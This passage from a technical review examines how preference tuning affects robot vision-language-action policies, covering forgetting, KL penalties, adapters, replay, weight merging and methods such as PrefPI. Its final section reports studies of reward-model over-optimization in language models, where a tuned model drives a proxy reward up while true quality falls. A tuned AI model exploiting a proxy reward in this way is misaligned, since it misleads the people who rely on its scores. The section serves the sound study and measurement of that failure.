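Research on continual learning, where a policy learns one task after another, also provides evidence on skill loss, although little of it involves human preferences. Two papers from March 2026 report that VLAs forget surprisingly little.

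Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for task success to train OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on sequences of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They took no special measures against forgetting. Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained π0 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, to imitate demonstrations, and mixed in some stored samples from earlier tasks, a technique called replay. Both papers measure forgetting as the average drop in success on a task after the policy has learned later ones.

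| Training | Policy | Replay | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | OpenVLA-OFT | none | 0.3 |
| Imitation | OpenVLA-OFT | none | 78.7 |
| Imitation | π0 | none | 69.6 |
| Imitation | π0 | 1,000 samples per task | −0.7 |
| Imitation | GR00T N1.5 | none | 75.2 |
| Imitation | GR00T N1.5 | 1,000 samples per task | 0.4 |

The OpenVLA-OFT rows come from a set of tasks that varies the positions of objects, and the other rows come from a set that varies the objects themselves. Despite their titles, the papers agree that a large VLA forgets severely when it imitates new demonstrations without replay, and each reports a different way to avoid this.

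Other studies found a much larger loss, but of a different ability, general visual understanding. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA twelve tests of this ability, such as answering questions about documents and charts. It scored zero on ten of them, while the vision-language model it was built on had scored well above zero on all twelve. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data. Its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general visual data did not prevent the decline.

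Since POPE uses yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognized the objects. These tests also compare a VLA with the model it was made from, whereas Hu and colleagues and Huihan Liu and colleagues start from a finished VLA. Their measurements therefore don't capture any visual understanding the VLA lost while learning to act. A base policy would likewise have suffered any such loss before preference tuning began.

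Even on robot tasks, measured forgetting depends heavily on the test. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a VLA with almost no forgetting in familiar scenes forgot heavily in altered ones, and that the gap widened as training went on. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a VLA imitated a sequence of real-world datasets. It also warns that many VLAs have already seen the standard benchmarks in pretraining, so good retention on those benchmarks may only reflect memorized skills.

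Low forgetting can also mean that there was little to forget. When Hu and colleagues replaced the VLA with a 12-million-parameter network, forgetting was a seemingly moderate 11.4 points. The small policy finished with 13% success on the tasks it had trained on, down from about 67% at the start, and 0% on held-out tasks.

A network with a low success rate on a skill may still retain some of it. Huihan Liu and colleagues first made π0 forget by keeping only ten samples per earlier task, then retrained it on a forgotten task's full data. It regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. On three of the four benchmarks, a small policy without pretraining took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time. So a VLA that has lost a skill may need little retraining to recover it, provided someone notices the loss and still has the data.

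### Learning from the policy's own runs

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own actions, while imitation learning trains it on the demonstrator's actions, even those the policy would almost never take.

Suppose a base policy grasps a can successfully from the side in 40% of runs and from above in 10%, and fails in the other 50%. Keeping only the successful runs and rescaling gives a policy that grasps from the side 80% of the time and from above 20%. Its reverse KL from the base policy is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If the demonstrator always grasps from above, perfect imitation also succeeds every time, but its reverse KL is log 10, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with a success-or-failure reward and under certain conditions on the available policies, reinforcement learning ends at the always-successful policy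 with the smallest reverse KL, even without a KL penalty.

They also found that how far a model's outputs move from the base model's during tuning predicts how much it forgets. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothing, tuned it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it got at clothing. Forward KL from the base network, measured only on the digits, explained almost all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and reverse KL explained nearly as much (0.93). The size of the change in the weights explained much less (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure). In language models, the R² for KL was lower, at 0.71.

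The practical attraction is that someone can measure this divergence without knowing which old skills are at risk. But it is a correlation, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack an explanation of why a shift on the new task should disturb old ones. Nor does it supply a safe limit for a robot. (Hu and colleagues cite this finding as a link with forward KL, but the formula they print is KL(tuned || base), which is reverse KL in the terms used here.)

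In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting depended on how close the training targets were to what the network already did, and reinforcement learning was not needed to limit it. They calculated the correct labels closest to the base network's own outputs, and ordinary supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already tuned by reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning had.

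Two methods aim to preserve skills with fewer resources. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples actions from the policy at recorded observations and rewards those close to the demonstrated action, with a reverse KL penalty. Training doesn't require running the robot. Average success in continual learning on LIBERO was 22% higher than with imitation, but this figure combines better learning with better retention. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) uses imitation but weights each sample by the model's confidence, to mimic the bounded updates of reinforcement learning. It needs no old data or reference model.

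A penalty can also be added to reinforcement learning. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) tuned OpenVLA with PPO, a task reward and a forward KL penalty toward a policy trained on demonstrations. They reduced the penalty to zero over the first 300,000 of a million steps. The tuned policy succeeded in 93% of familiar scenes and 77% of altered ones, compared with 75% and 64% for PPO alone after the same number of steps. PPO alone caught up after two million steps. The penalty therefore sped up learning without making the policy less robust, but the tests covered only variations of the trained task, not other skills.

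### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the tuned layer uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is much smaller than the dimensions of W₀.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with rank-32 adapters produced the 0.3 points of forgetting shown in the table above. Training all the weights instead raised forgetting to 40.9 points. The final policy's success rate on the trained tasks was only 7%, so the loss looks as much like a collapse of training as ordinary forgetting. Adapters didn't prevent forgetting in imitation learning, where the policy that lost 78.7 points was also trained with them.

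The limited room for damage at low rank doesn't seem to explain why so little was forgotten, or at least not fully. With rank 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, even though the changes had about the same average effective rank per layer as in full training (303 and 325). However, full training spread its changes very unevenly over the layers, and their total size, measured by the nuclear norm, was about ten times larger. Hu and colleagues emphasize the unevenness, but the difference in size could matter just as much, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

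They found that models that produce actions by diffusion or flow matching often needed tighter restraints during training, such as a lower adapter rank. They suspect that these models' action heads drift more easily. Many of the preference-tuned policies in this literature use diffusion or flow matching, so the adapter settings that worked for OpenVLA-OFT may be too loose for them.

Adapters also protect visual understanding. Hancock and colleagues used LoRA to train a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model on robot actions written as text, such as a command to move forward 4.2 centimeters. The model kept more than 85% of its performance on the visual tests. A version trained with arbitrary tokens in place of digits scored about as well on those tests but made less use of its knowledge when controlling the robot. When told to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, it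 succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 60% for the text version.

A blunter option is to freeze whole parts of the network. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze one of the two image encoders of a small VLA while training it on robot data. Success in altered scenes rose from 8.9% to 33.6%. Freezing the language layers instead left the robot almost unable to act. On a second benchmark, freezing the same encoder made hardly any difference in unfamiliar tasks, so the right part to freeze seems to depend on the setting.

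### The size and breadth of pretraining

Hu and colleagues argue that large networks forget less because they have more directions in which to change without affecting old skills. If the weights change by Δ, the loss on the old tasks rises by roughly

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the old behavior is to each weight. They calculated the average sensitivity along the direction in which the new task pushes the weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the 12-million-parameter policy.

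Those two networks differ in pretraining as well as size. Huihan Liu and colleagues kept the architecture of π0 fixed and varied only the pretraining. With plenty of replay, all versions forgot little, but the version trained from scratch averaged 66% success, while the pretrained versions averaged 86% and 90%. With less replay, the pretrained versions also forgot less than the one trained from scratch.

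The breadth of pretraining also seems to affect how much a policy forgets. In *SAMBAR* (2026), a broadly pretrained policy tuned on one new task with LoRA retained 91.9% of its earlier performance. When the starting policy was π0.5 trained on only 32 simulated tasks, every method in the comparison except SAMBAR's own caused severe forgetting. Diffusion policies trained on a single task, like the one for block pushing, may therefore be a poor guide to how a large VLA behaves under preference tuning, and vice versa.

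### Replaying old data

Replay is the simplest protection for someone who still has the original demonstrations. With only 100 stored samples per task, about 2% of the data, the two VLAs tested by Huihan Liu and colleagues forgot roughly 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small policies. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks instead of training on old data, barely helped. On the same tasks, π0 forgot 61 points with it and 70 without it.

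Training a policy on corrections, like training it on demonstrations, can erase skills it already has. In *RECALL* (2026), a VLA trained only on new examples of recovering from mistakes lost its ability to do tasks it had already learned. Mixing the old data into training kept success on those tasks at 95.6%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, observed that with too little replay, an old instruction could trigger a goal the robot had learned later. Their remedy is to freeze a copy of the earlier policy, give it old instructions with current camera images, and train the new policy to respond as the copy does. This covers old instructions that don't come up in training, which the usual KL penalty doesn't cover. The method needs a list of old instructions but few old demonstrations. With the same amount of stored data, it led to less forgetting than replay alone.

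Replay does not always help. When Hu and colleagues added it to reinforcement learning that already caused almost no forgetting, success stayed the same or fell slightly.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, let the policy change freely and then take back part of the change. Their method, RETAIN, averages the weights θ of the two policies:

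θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_base + α θ_tuned.

They tuned a VLA on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, either wiping a whiteboard or putting plates in a rack, and tested it on a real robot arm. Policies tuned with ordinary methods succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials in the scene where people had recorded the demonstrations, but only 30% to 50% in new scenes. The merged policies succeeded in more than 60% of trials in new scenes on the plate task and nearly 80% on the whiteboard task. On 44 other real-world tasks, they did about as well as the base policy. Merging worked best when the tuning data also included some of the original data.

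In simulation, averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights. This fits a result from Huihan Liu and colleagues, who swapped parts between earlier and later versions of π0. They found that changes to the vision-language part caused more forgetting than changes to the part that produces actions.

RETAIN worked less well for Hu and colleagues. In their sequences of tasks, it reached 66%, 77% and 86% success on three benchmarks, compared with 81%, 93% and 90% for plain reinforcement learning, and it didn't reduce forgetting. Merging may have lowered success because it discards a fixed share of what the policy learns in each round. If a round of training starts at weights θ and changes them by Δ, the merged policy has weights θ + αΔ. That loss is worthwhile when imitation has overshot, but not when there was little forgetting to undo.

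For preference tuning, merging is more practical than a KL penalty because α can be changed after training, whereas changing β requires training again. Testing each value of α requires only robot trials. Yadav and colleagues tried just three values of α on the real robot and picked one using a single validation scene. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) uses merging for a related purpose, to restore a finished VLA's lost language and vision abilities without further training.

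### What may not carry over to preference pairs

Apart from the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the robot results above come from task rewards or demonstrations. Like reinforcement learning, preference tuning on recorded pairs pushes the policy away from bad actions as well as toward good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether training on bad examples protects old skills. They tuned a language model on science questions in four ways, with or without bad examples and with or without samples from the model itself, and found that the protection came from using the model's own samples. SimPO, a preference loss that trained on fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as imitation, while reinforcement learning without bad examples caused as little as the full version.

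This suggests a risk for DPO on robots, but the evidence is indirect because SimPO has no reference policy and its rejected answers came from another model. Robot preference pairs vary in where they come from. *GRAPE* draws both halves of each pair from the current policy's runs, which should keep the targets close to what the policy already does. In *FlowPRO*, the rejected half is the robot's own mistake, but the preferred half is a person's correction, which the policy might never have produced. If forgetting increases with divergence on robots too, training on pairs like *FlowPRO*'s should make the policy lose more old skills. Likelihood displacement would add to the loss because it can move the policy far from both halves of the pair.

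When a preference concerns only one task, training a separate adapter for it may prevent any loss of skill on other tasks. Hu and colleagues tested a method that gives each task its own added parameters. It forgot nothing, because learning a new task doesn't change the parameters used for earlier ones, and its success was within two points of ordinary sequential training on all three benchmarks. A robot could load a shirt-folding adapter when asked to fold a shirt and run the unchanged base policy the rest of the time. This doesn't work for a preference that applies to everything the robot does, such as moving more slowly around people, and the robot could still lose other ways of doing the tuned task.

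## How far a policy can be moved toward a user's style

A KL penalty protects a policy's skills by keeping its behavior close to the base policy's, but this is a problem when the user wants something the base policy almost never does. Suppose a robot lifts a cube high enough to clear an obstacle in one run out of 1,000. A batch of 50 runs would contain no such lift 95% of the time, so the user would usually have no high lift to choose. Even with a perfect reward model and a penalty weight of β = 1, the high lift would have to score 6.9 points more than the usual one before the optimal policy chose it half the time.

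*PrefPI* defines a policy's "effective support" as the set of runs whose probability density under the policy is at least a small threshold ε. Tuning can make a behavior in this set more common, but to reach a behavior outside the set, training first has to get the robot to do something closer to that behavior.

### Reaching rare behavior in rounds

The PrefPI method does this by repeating five steps:

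1. Run the current policy, 30 to 50 times per round in the experiments with the VLA π0.5.
2. Let the user select the runs they like best, such as the top 40%.
3. Add every successful run to a store that also holds the successes from earlier rounds.
4. Train one network in two modes. With a marker in the instruction it imitates the selected runs, and without the marker it imitates the store.
5. Combine the two modes into the policy for the next round.

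The last step uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each denoising step, the network computes one output without the marker, u, and one with it, c. The robot then uses

u + w(c − u).

With w = 1, the robot imitates the selected runs. The π0.5 experiments used w = 5, which goes five times as far in the same direction. If the two modes produced bell curves of equal width, centered on lifts of 10 and 11 cm, the guided policy would in theory center on 15 cm. That could be higher than the lift in any run the user selected.

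An idealized formula shows how guidance relates to a KL penalty. Let g(τ) be the probability that the user selects run τ from a batch. Guidance then gives

p_guided(τ) ∝ p(τ) · g(τ)ʷ.

This is the closed form for KL-penalized tuning, with log g as the reward and β = 1/w. With w = 5, each round works like a KL-penalized update with β = 0.2, measured from the current policy instead of the original one. Since g can't exceed 1, the formula also limits how fast a behavior can spread. If the user selects 16 of 40 runs, no run can become more than about 3.2 times as probable in one round. The one-in-1,000 lift could reach 3% after three rounds and become the usual behavior after six or seven. A real network can move faster because it extrapolates, as in the bell-curve example.

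*PrefPI* includes a proof that, under this formula, a larger w never makes the average run less preferred, but there is no such guarantee for task success.

### What the store of successes protects

The store acts partly like a KL penalty because it keeps older ways of completing the task in the training data, much like the continued imitation that Shan and colleagues used as forward KL. But it leaves out failures, which a KL penalty would preserve along with everything else the base policy does. In the π0.5 experiments, the selected runs also came only from successes, so neither mode learned from a failed run.

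However, the store does not keep the policy near its starting point. With w = 5, the guidance formula becomes 5c − 4u, which pushes the robot away from the store's typical behavior. Because old runs stay in the store, that typical behavior lags behind the newest selected runs. The difference between the modes could therefore grow each round and strengthen the push. The method has no term that increases with distance from the base policy to counteract this. The store also contains only runs of the tuned task, so it does not directly protect other skills.

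### Gains on a real robot and losses in simulation

*PrefPI* tuned π0.5 on a real WidowX arm to change how it put a cube on a plate. The model could not do this task at first, so *PrefPI* trained it on 100 demonstrations to get a base policy. With 150 labeled runs, the height at which the robot carried the cube rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and another three rounds added only 0.6 cm. In a separate experiment with 150 labeled runs, a preference for speed cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. A third preference made the robot throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

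The losses were larger in simulation, where a formula rather than a person ranked the successful runs. Tuning raised the height of a carried bowl by 65% within 320 runs and moved a plate about twice as far in the preferred direction within 200 runs. Speed improved by 25% to 38% on three tasks. In most of these experiments, success was still above 90% about halfway through the policy's total shift, but further tuning reduced it by 20% to 30%. A user who can accept half the change may therefore lose very little success, so the choice of when to stop tuning matters.

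All these success rates are for the tuned task. The evaluation did not test whether π0.5 could still do its other tasks, so it does not show how much skill the policy lost on them.

### Comparison with other ways of steering

The team also compared PrefPI with other methods on three simulated tasks that required behavior outside the base policy's effective support. Each method received the same number of preference labels and collected new ones from its current policy in every round. PrefPI produced the largest shift on two of the tasks (dropping a can farther to one side and moving it faster). DPO lagged behind PrefPI on all three.

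In the third task, the robot had to take a longer detour before lifting an object. FDPP, the method from the block-pushing study, produced a larger detour and a higher success rate than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to about 30%. But FDPP made no meaningful progress on speed, and it used about twice as many robot runs as PrefPI for the same number of labels.

Noise steering freezes the base policy and trains only a small second network to choose the starting noise. It barely changed the behavior on any of the three. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as DSRL. DSRL makes the denoising steps deterministic, so the observation and the starting noise fully determine the action. Luo and colleagues' selector and Liang and colleagues' tuning of π0 are versions of the same idea.

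DSRL works well when the base policy can already do the task some of the time. With success as the reward, Wagenmaker and colleagues used 80 practice runs to raise π0's successes at turning on a real toaster from 5 to 18 in 20 trials. But if the demonstrators all acted alike, many different noise samples lead to almost the same action, so the second network has few distinct actions to choose from. Freezing the weights therefore also tightly limits new behavior, and Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that the base policy determines what their method can explore and that some policies may not be steerable at all.

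PrefPI's guidance brought no clear benefit when the preferred behavior was within the base policy's effective support. In a test where the base policies succeeded about half the time and the preference was for success, repeatedly imitating the preferred runs worked slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks.

### Why varied demonstrations help

*PrefPI* attributes the poor result on the lifting task to a lack of variety in the base policy. Over 250 runs, the policy's detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, about 1% of the mean. The standard deviation was 6.8% of the mean for the simulated π0.5 detours and 27.2% for the real robot.

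These percentages strongly affect the KL divergence. If detours follow a bell curve whose width stays fixed, doubling the average detour gives a reverse KL of about 3,700 for the lifting policy, 110 for the simulated π0.5 and 7 for the real robot. A penalty weight that allows this change on the real robot would prevent it on the lifting task.

A controlled experiment supports the explanation. The team trained two versions of π0.5, each on 100 synthetic demonstrations with carrying heights centered on 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After tuning, the policy trained on the wider range carried the bowl at about 24 cm with more than 85% success. The other reached only about 20 cm, and its success fell to roughly 50%. An engineer who expects users to differ therefore has a reason to collect varied demonstrations before anyone states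 a preference.

### Showing the robot a new way to fold

People can also demonstrate behavior that the robot would never try by itself. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) used this approach to change how real robot arms folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. They defined three ways to fold each garment and treated each in turn as the user's preference. The base policy had learned one of the other two ways from 100 demonstrations. They then tuned it on 60 demonstrations of the preferred way and 60 of the third way, which were labeled as rejected.

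They compared four preference losses with plain fine-tuning, which imitates only the preferred demonstrations. DPO and KTO are the losses described earlier, adapted to denoising errors. RPO compares each preferred demonstration with all the rejected ones in the training batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. Their own method, RKO, adds this kind of weighting to KTO. With q = +1 for a preferred sample and −1 for a rejected one, each sample has the value

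σ( q · { β[e_base(A) − e_tuned(A)] − Q } ),

and training maximizes the weighted average. Q is a threshold like the z in HAPO. The published formula has the two errors in the opposite order, which would train the policy away from the preferred fold, so it is probably a misprint.

Each correct pick or place earned partial credit, and a complete fold scored 1. The table shows each garment's average score across the three preferences, with ten runs per preference.

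| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | Preferences where it beat plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 9 of 9 |

In Moletta and colleagues' scores, only RKO beat plain fine-tuning for every preference, though they conclude that preference losses do so consistently. Averaged over all nine preferences, RKO scored 0.69 and plain fine-tuning 0.56. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred, ignoring variation between training runs. The results don't show a clear difference between RKO and KTO, and DPO was no better overall than plain fine-tuning. The preference losses also had the advantage of 60 rejected demonstrations that plain fine-tuning did not use.

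DPO may have suffered because the saved version of each policy chosen for testing was the one with the best difference in reward between preferred and rejected demonstrations. The *FlowPRO* results showed that this difference can look good even as the policy becomes less likely to reproduce either kind of demonstration.

RKO also needs enough data. In a test on one trousers fold with only 20 preferred demonstrations, it did worse than every other method, and the robot often ended up in situations unlike any in its training data.

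Moletta and colleagues say that preference losses retain knowledge from the pretrained policy, but they scored only the preferred fold and did not test whether the tuned policies could still produce the original one. Their results therefore show only that earlier training helped with the preferred fold. The policies also have no input for choosing a fold, so a second person in the household who liked the original one could not request it.

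### Stating the preference instead of retraining

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that retraining for each new preference is impractical once a robot is in use, and presents a method called *ReStruct* to address this. One alternative to retraining is to make the preference an input to the policy. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review, describes a humanoid controller that takes a weight setting how far the robot follows commands and how far it yields to contact. The user can change this weight without any training.

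Many VLAs already accept written instructions, so a user could try adding a preference to the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences concern the path or speed, skill preferences concern techniques such as picking up a mug by its handle, and user profiles affect the choice of object. Each run receives a preference label of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and the satisfaction score is the average label, with failed tasks counted as zero.

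Without preference training, π0.5 succeeded in 97.5% of runs with a motion preference and 100% with a skill preference, but its satisfaction scores were 24.4% and 25.0%. Each score is a quarter of the success rate, as it would be if every successful run had received the lowest label above zero. The robot may have ignored the preferences almost completely. With user profiles, success and satisfaction were both 19.1%. The benchmark's overall satisfaction score for π0.5, 37.9%, must be wrong because it is higher than all three of these satisfaction scores.

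Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 with low-rank adapters on demonstrations that came with a written preference. They varied whether training also included ordinary demonstrations and, if so, the order of the two kinds.

| Training data | Success with no preference stated | Satisfaction, all preferences | Satisfaction, motion preferences | Satisfaction, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | not reported | 82.5% | 85.4% | 42.6% |
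| Ordinary data, then preferences | 52.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| Both mixed together | 91.0% | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.1% |

The last column is for prompts that convey the preference through the task description, for example by mentioning that a mug has just come out of the microwave.

Conditioning a policy on a preference evidently isn't enough to protect its base behavior. When preference training came last, the policy succeeded in only about half of the ordinary tasks, even though nobody had asked it to do them differently. Mixing in ordinary data prevented most of this loss, but the policy then followed motion preferences less well than it did after training on preferences alone. In a separate experiment, demonstrations of the same scenes without a preference also helped the policy learn the preferences. Li and colleagues suggest that such data teaches the policy to respond to the stated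 preference rather than the layout of the scene.

The learned preferences also transferred poorly. In new layouts, preference satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4% for the policy trained only on preferences. After learning two preferences separately, a policy satisfied both together in only 25% of runs. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33% of runs, the preference in 29% and neither in the rest.

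Another obstacle is the need to label demonstrations by preference. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a preference recognizer on labeled tasks and uses it to label demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, the recognizer was 96.4% accurate, and the resulting policy followed preferences 24.4 points more often than ordinary fine-tuning and succeeded at the task about as often. But the new demonstrations must already contain the preferred behavior, and the method recognizes only a fixed list of preferences.

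### Styles that vary continuously

Words are a blunt way to specify pressure or tightness. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) therefore represent style as a single number, z. During training, an encoder assigns a value of z to each demonstration, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration from that value. An extra loss makes differences in z proportional to differences in movement:

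(|zᵢ − zⱼ| − k · d(i, j))²,

where d is the average distance between the states of demonstrations i and j at matching times, and k is a learned constant. A language model receives descriptions of the two extreme styles and turns the user's request into a value of z between them.

Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real robot and a human partner. When only the two extremes of style were labeled, TacStyle came closer to the requested styles than policies that took the wording of the request directly. Those policies performed comparably only when they had labels for every style in the training data. When the user repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, TacStyle loosened it step by step, while the comparison policies soon settled on one fold.

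A language model, rather than people, wrote the requests, and the main measure was the position of the robot's hand, not the force it applied. The method also handles only one dimension of style, so it can't yet process a request to wipe "firmly but slowly". Since z stays between the extremes in the demonstrations, TacStyle can produce styles between them but is not designed to go beyond them.

### Several users of one robot

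A policy can also take the user's identity as an input. In *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) give each user a digital key that rescales values inside the network. Training rewards the user's preferred behavior when the key is correct and the original behavior when it is wrong or missing. This continued training on the original behavior preserves it, even though the weights are not frozen. In an image-labeling test, performance held steady until about 16 users shared a network, then declined.

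Without such a separation, one user's style can persist after that user leaves. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated users who took turns correcting a shared policy. One user preferred a particular gap in a wall, and that user's corrections raised the robot's use of the gap by 66 percentage points. After that user left, corrections from the others, who all preferred a different gap, reduced the excess to 18 points in two rounds. The excess then leveled off at about 10 points because training kept reusing the departed user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the excess to 1 point after eight rounds. A store like PrefPI's could also preserve an earlier user's style, since it removes runs only for failing the task.

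Giving each user a separate adapter does not always prevent skill loss. Pathak and Krishna gave each user a low-rank adapter on a frozen base policy, but kept the other users' adapters active while training it. Deleting one adapter then reduced success on a simulated arm from 76% to 2%, because the adapters had come to depend on one another. An engineer would probably have to train an adapter with the others switched off to make it removable.

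## How closely this matches over-optimization in language models

Several preference losses that robot researchers use, including DPO and KTO, began as methods for language models. Researchers have also measured over-optimization more thoroughly in language models, because sampling another answer is far easier than running a robot again.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to plot a tuned model's true quality against its distance from the starting model, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these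 labels and optimized a language model against each proxy. They then scored the results with the gold model.

The language model experiments used two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 5.9 even at n = 1,000. PPO changes the model's weights, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

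With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of KL(tuned || base), these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β come from fitting the measurements, and this β is not the penalty weight. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data well, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

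### Finding the peak

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where its derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or d² = 7.4 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
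| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The peak is broad, so an engineer who knows roughly where it lies doesn't need to stop exactly there. Whatever the values of α and β, this formula implies that stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the best possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%.

The peak's position is sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats and raises the best gain by 12%. Larger proxy reward models had this kind of effect in the reinforcement learning runs, where one value of α fitted every proxy size and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Increasing the size of the tuned language model from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters reduced the gain from tuning, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

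Training proxies on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would raise the gold score more slowly than expected but never lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped improving them.

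Collecting new labels during tuning should reduce this kind of error. If tuning covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. The result is still a reason to collect labels in rounds, as *PrefPI* does.

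The same rise and fall occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy whose score could rise, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. They used seven penalty weights and three losses. If x is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, DPO minimizes −log σ(x), IPO minimizes (x − 1)², and SLiC minimizes max(0, 1 − x). GPT-4 compared each model's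 summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate took the place of the gold score.

With all three losses, performance rose and then fell. When the penalty weight was small, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimization, probably because its loss rises again when the gap exceeds 1, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

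The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't favor the formula's logarithmic term.

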